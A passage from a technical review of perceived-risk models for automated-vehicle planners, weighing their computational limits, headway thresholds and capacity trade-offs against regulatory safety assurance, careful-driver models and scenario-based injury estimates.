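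He and colleagues propose their Potential Collision Avoidance Difficulty model (PCAD) as a cost or limit for planners, but no published planner appears to use it. Its equations roughly predict how a car using PCAD would follow another at the same speed. The modelled risk is then nearly proportional to the speed weight divided by the gap. If the limit were set to give a headway of 2 seconds at 100 km/h, the speed exponent fitted to the merging events would give about 2.8 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.6 seconds at 150 km/h. In Siebert and colleagues' experiments, the headway at which people began to feel at risk hardly changed between these speeds. PCAD would therefore need to be refitted to ordinary car-following before a planner used it on the road.

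### Practical difficulties

A planner that updates ten times per second has 100 ms for each decision, enough for only about 35 evaluations of PCAD at the computing speed measured for merging vehicles. Leng and colleagues' planner took 51 ms on average and at most 71 ms in the real car. In their tests, computing time rose steeply as the planner planned further ahead or in finer steps.

Many optimisers improve a plan by following the slope of the cost function, but some risk models have no usable slope at important points. When the subject vehicle heads straight for a car in its lane, PCAD's value falls equally fast whether the vehicle moves left or right, so the value peaks sharply where the planner has to choose a side. PODAR keeps only the worst combination of moment and object, so its slope can change abruptly when a different object becomes the worst. Expected severity averages over many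 possible positions, so it varies more smoothly. Risk Maps avoids the problem by comparing a fixed set of speeds, and hybrid MPC avoids it by treating each lane as a separate option.

When several vehicles are nearby, Leng and colleagues add up their risks, PODAR uses the highest, and Tolksdorf and colleagues use the average. If one vehicle has a risk of 6 and five others have none, the sum and the maximum are 6 but the average is 1. A planner that uses the average can therefore respond less to a dangerous car because harmless ones are nearby. If all six have a risk of 6, the sum is 36, while the maximum and the average are both 6. The controlled rating experiments did not vary the number of threatening vehicles, so they do not favour any of the three rules.

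People differ enough in the headway at which they begin to feel at risk to justify adjustable planners. But a setting learned from someone's own driving could copy bad habits, since experience can leave drivers unafraid of margins that are too short. The late warnings given to confident drivers in Puphal and colleagues' work illustrate this danger. A personal setting therefore needs a minimum margin that does not depend on anyone's feelings, and legal safety requirements can help set it.

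A car that avoids every alarming situation may hold up other traffic. After *SAFER* retrained its planner on the planner's own experience, collisions with vehicles fell from 20.6 to 16.0 per 100 km of simulated driving, and collisions with pedestrians fell from 8.8 to 5.5. But the car got stuck in 11.0% of runs, up from 6.6%, and its overall driving score did not improve significantly.

Longer headways also reduce a lane's capacity. At 100 km/h, a lane of 5 m cars carries about 1,650 cars per hour with headways of 2 seconds and about 1,340 with headways of 2.5 seconds, a loss of nearly a fifth. Based on the thresholds in Siebert and colleagues' simulator, the longer headway would reduce the share of people who feel at risk from about 45% to 15%. But it would also leave more room for other drivers to cut in, which may be more alarming than the shorter headway.

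### Whether passengers notice

The simulator study *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation* provides the closest evidence on how automated driving feels. Twenty-four people first drove themselves and then rated four automated driving styles as they experienced them, including a replay of their own drive. They liked the replay best, but the difference was significant only against a fast controller, particularly on sharp bends.

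This is good evidence that an automated car's driving style affects how people judge it, and that speed in bends matters. It does not show that a perceived-risk model can produce the preferred style, because a replay reproduces all of a person's driving habits at once. The comparison of controllers that Kolekar and colleagues had to abandon would have tested this more directly.

In a convincing test, the same people would ride the same route with the risk term switched on and off, without knowing which was which, and rate risk and comfort separately. The two drives should take the same amount of time. Otherwise, the passengers might prefer the risk-aware planner only because it drives more slowly, which a lower speed setting would also achieve.

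## Perceived risk in safety assurance

Safety assurance means producing evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe, based on its actual risk, the likelihood and severity of harm. Manufacturers present this evidence in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Passengers' ratings would not establish that the car is safe, even if a perceived-risk term in the planner made them feel much safer. Showing that a car is safe takes different evidence from showing that it feels safe, because a software change can make passengers feel safer while increasing the actual risk, or the reverse.

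### A longer gap that adds danger

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h, 40 m behind another car and 12 m ahead of a van. Its headway to the car in front is 1.4 seconds. Judging by the thresholds in Siebert and colleagues' simulator, about 80% of people would feel at risk. Opening the gap to 56 m, a headway of 2 seconds, would reduce that share to about 45%. To open the gap quickly, the planner brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds, then briefly holds the lower speed, 6 m/s below the original.

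If the van driver brakes equally hard after a delay of $t_r$ seconds, the gap behind shrinks by

$$\Delta g = 6\,t_r \text{ metres}$$

A delay of one second leaves 6 m, and a delay of more than about two seconds leads to a collision. Suppose that one van driver in 1,000 is distracted for that long and that 10% of the collisions injure someone. The braking then causes 100 injuries per million such manoeuvres. Keeping the 40 m gap is also dangerous, since the car ahead may brake, but an automated car can react within a fraction of a second. If keeping the gap leads to a crash once in 50,000 cases and 20% of the crashes injure someone, it causes 4 injuries per million cases.

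With these invented probabilities, the braking makes the actual risk 25 times higher, but the passengers see the gap ahead grow and feel safer. A planner that keeps the short gap until the van has dropped back lowers the actual risk but leaves its passengers more uneasy. The Driver's Risk Field (DRF) would assign the braking a lower risk, because its field extends only forwards.

Perceived risk can also change even when the car's movements stay the same. In a simulator experiment on user interfaces by He, combined visual and spoken information improved perceived safety and trust the most, although interfaces alone had limited effect in highly critical events. If ratings improve after a software update, the cause might therefore be better announcements rather than a change in how the car drives.

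### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. This definition does not depend on how safe people feel.

New UN rules require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). Manufacturers also need audited safety management and must keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

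The UN's vehicle forum adopted these rules on 24 June 2026 as both a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do.

The EU has allowed driverless vehicles since 2022, but only for certain uses and up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. The European Commission began preparing to lift that limit in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), starting with cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h.

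The United States voted for the UN rules but has no federal performance standard for automated driving. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that work on such a standard began in March 2026. By law, the standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. A perceived-risk formula could be objective, since it always gives the same output for the same movements. But it would hardly meet a need for safety unless lower values corresponded to fewer or milder injuries.

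### Models of a careful driver

Testing whether a system matches a competent and careful driver requires a specification of what such a driver does. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, includes two models of this driver. They help determine which collisions the automated car must avoid, namely those that the model driver could have avoided.

In the first model, developed in Japan, another car counts as cutting in once it has strayed 0.375 m from its usual line, and as dangerous when the time to collision is below 2 seconds. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds.

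At the running example's closing speed of 8.3 m/s, the gap shrinks by 9.6 m before the braking starts, 4.5 m while it builds up and another 2.4 m until the speeds match, a total of 16.5 m. The model driver can therefore barely avoid a car that cuts in 17 m ahead but would hit one 15 m ahead.

The first step is called risk perception in the regulation, but it represents only the time a driver needs to recognise a cut-in. People can feel at risk much earlier, as Siebert and colleagues' participants did while following a car at a constant distance.

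The second model, the fuzzy safety model, comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It resembles a perceived-risk model more closely, because it calculates a value between 0 and 1 that determines how hard the driver brakes. Leaving out a small margin for stationary vehicles, the value starts to rise when the gap falls below

$$d_{safe} = v_s \tau + \frac{v_s^2}{2b_{comf}} - \frac{v_n^2}{2b_n}$$

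Here $\tau$ is a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, $b_{comf}$ is comfortable braking at 4 m/s², and $b_n$ is the hardest braking expected of the car ahead, 7 m/s². The value reaches 1 at the shorter distance found by setting $b_{comf}$ to 6 m/s².

When both cars travel at 100 km/h, the model's value starts to rise at a gap of 62 m, a headway of 2.2 seconds. That is close to the 1.9 seconds at which people began to feel at risk. But the model's headway increases from 1.5 seconds at 50 km/h to 3.0 seconds at 150 km/h, while people's thresholds hardly changed with speed. The model is based on stopping distances rather than ratings, so it describes a cautious response, not how much risk people feel.

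ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for scenario-based testing of automated vehicles, uses a similar benchmark. Testers look for reasonably foreseeable situations in which a competent and careful driver could prevent a crash, regardless of whether that driver would be frightened.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in 2017, is a set of rules meant to ensure that a car is never at fault in a collision, not to imitate a driver. For following distance, RSS assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes only moderately. If the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 1-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the required gap at 100 km/h is 91 m, or 3.3 seconds. Most people would feel no risk at a somewhat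 shorter gap, even though it would break this rule.

Waymo's reference model represents a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. This driver starts to respond when events differ from what they expected, with a delay estimated from real crashes and near-crashes. Waymo simulated 16 versions of real fatal crashes in which its car had to respond to another road user's mistake. The model driver avoided 10 of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 12, a difference too small to establish much by itself. The model includes surprise, which is a different mental state from perceived risk. For example, a passenger who has watched a lorry drift closer for ten seconds may be frightened without being surprised.

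None of these models predicts how much risk a person feels, but the UN may let manufacturers use other approaches. Under the proposed guidance text summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, and no approach would count as better than the others.

### Estimating injuries scenario by scenario

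Assurance also needs an estimate of how often harm will occur. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for exposure (0 to 4), severity (0 to 3) and controllability (0 to 3), where a high controllability score means that people can hardly avoid the harm. Events whose ratings add up to 10 face the strictest requirements. De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021) object in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* that these ratings depend on the experts who make them and that the five resulting levels are too coarse.

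Their alternative begins by dividing the traffic that a system will meet into categories of scenario, such as cut-ins. They count how often each category occurs in recorded driving, simulate how the system responds and estimate how many collisions and injuries would follow. For a category $C$, the calculation amounts to

$$\text{risk}_C = E[n_C] \cdot P(\text{collision} \mid C) \cdot P(\text{injury} \mid \text{collision})$$

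where $E[n_C]$ is the expected number of encounters per hour. The result is a number of injuries, which a regulator can compare with crash statistics. This is a much better basis for a safety claim than a perceived-risk score, though it is only as good as the recordings and the simulation. Rare conditions such as heavy rain or a dirty sensor are the hardest to cover.

De Gelder and colleagues also argue that the calculation should include a human who can step in. For Level 2 systems, this creates a link between perceived and actual risk. Suppose that a car meets two cut-ins per hour, that its automation mishandles one in 10,000, that the driver corrects 90% of these errors in time and that 20% of the remaining collisions injure someone. The risk is then

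$$2 \cdot 0.0001 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 0.2 = 0.000004 \text{ injuries per hour}$$

or one injury in 250,000 hours. If smoother driving makes the errors less alarming, so that drivers correct only 80% of them, the risk doubles. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a developer should not reduce a Level 2 driver's perceived risk without checking whether the driver still intervenes.

In more recent work, partly from de Gelder's institute, TNO in the Netherlands, the car calculates actual risk as it drives. Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, started from German records of 1,541 pedestrians killed or severely injured by cars. They designed their vehicle for the four most frequent types of accident, which accounted for 75% of these casualties. When the car detects an imminent collision, it calculates the risk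 of emergency steering, emergency braking and carrying on, allowing for uncertainty in the pedestrian's movements, and chooses the option with the lowest risk.

A sudden swerve may well frighten the people on board more than braking would. A planner that minimised their perceived risk could therefore brake even when swerving would be better for the pedestrian. Tolksdorf and colleagues test how an emergency system performs. Such tests can support a safety case, but they do not replace an estimate of how often the whole vehicle will cause harm.

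### What perceived-risk models could contribute

Developers record more driving than they can examine, so they could use a perceived-risk model to select scenes for closer inspection. It would have to compete with simpler measures. GlobalAutoRegs summarises European Commission research that used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Perceived-risk models have been compared with ratings, but those comparisons do not show whether the models would select scenes better than these measures. Developers should also use such a model only to add scenes for inspection, not to rule any out, because people can fail to recognise real danger, as the test-track crashes suggest.

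Predicting takeovers at Level 2 is more directly relevant to safety. According to UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, drivers supervise a system less closely the better it works. A perceived-risk model might be most useful for finding moments when actual risk is high but predicted perceived risk is low, since drivers are then least likely to take over.

The evidence for this use is still limited. Few people in He's first simulator study braked, and the DRF's test-track results concern groups of road sectors rather than single takeovers. A convincing study would predict when individual drivers take over on roads not used to fit the model, and would count missed takeovers as well as false alarms. The need for such evidence is growing because a UN working party endorsed wider rules for Level 2 systems in January 2026. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted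 driving rules* (2026) criticises the rules for making way for risky technology.

Perceived-risk models are better suited to setting targets for comfort and trust, because several were fitted to people's ratings. A study by He found that trust fell after high-risk encounters, so a manufacturer has good reason to limit them even when the car has them under control. The models predict average ratings far better than individual ones, so a target should apply to a group, such as the share of riders who rate a trip above 5 out of 10. Manufacturers would also need ratings from real roads, since following distances seem to feel riskier in simulators. Meeting the target would support a claim about comfort, but the safety case would still need its own evidence.

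A model could also compare two versions of the driving software in the same simulated scenes. This requires less accuracy, because the model only has to rank the versions correctly. But if the new version's planner minimises the model's own formula, a better score is almost guaranteed and is weak evidence that passengers will perceive less risk, so people also have to rate the drives. If each person rides with both versions and the difference between their two ratings has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a study needs about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of half a point. The developer should report the change in estimated injuries next to the change in ratings, so that an improvement like the longer gap in front of the van is not mistaken for progress.

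### Around deployed robotaxis

Robotaxis now carry passengers in several cities, so it should be possible to study perceived risk outside simulators. But official records mainly cover events that harm or obstruct people. Between June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. The reports do not include ratings of how safe anyone felt. They also cannot be used to determine which kind of system is safer, because these figures are counts rather than rates.

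Holland & Knight (2026) quote a July 2026 letter in which NHTSA told developers that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. The letter is evidence of interference, but it does not show whether the crews felt endangered or merely obstructed. A planner that reduced its passengers' perceived risk would not necessarily have kept out of the crews' way.

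Some evidence suggests that other road users want to know when a car is driving itself. GlobalAutoRegs summarises surveys from Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany in which about 70% of respondents supported making automated driving visible from the outside. Japan has cited this result in favour of a special lamp. But wanting to recognise an automated car is different from feeling unsafe near one, and the lamp could make people more relaxed or more wary.

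In a field study, researchers could ask riders to rate particular moments of a trip and match their answers to the car's recordings. But riders have chosen to get into a robotaxi, so they probably trust it more than other people do. Pedestrians and cyclists have not made that choice, and researchers would have to question them separately, soon after a car had passed. The existing models cannot replace these answers, because the models are based on ratings from people who judged the traffic from inside a car.
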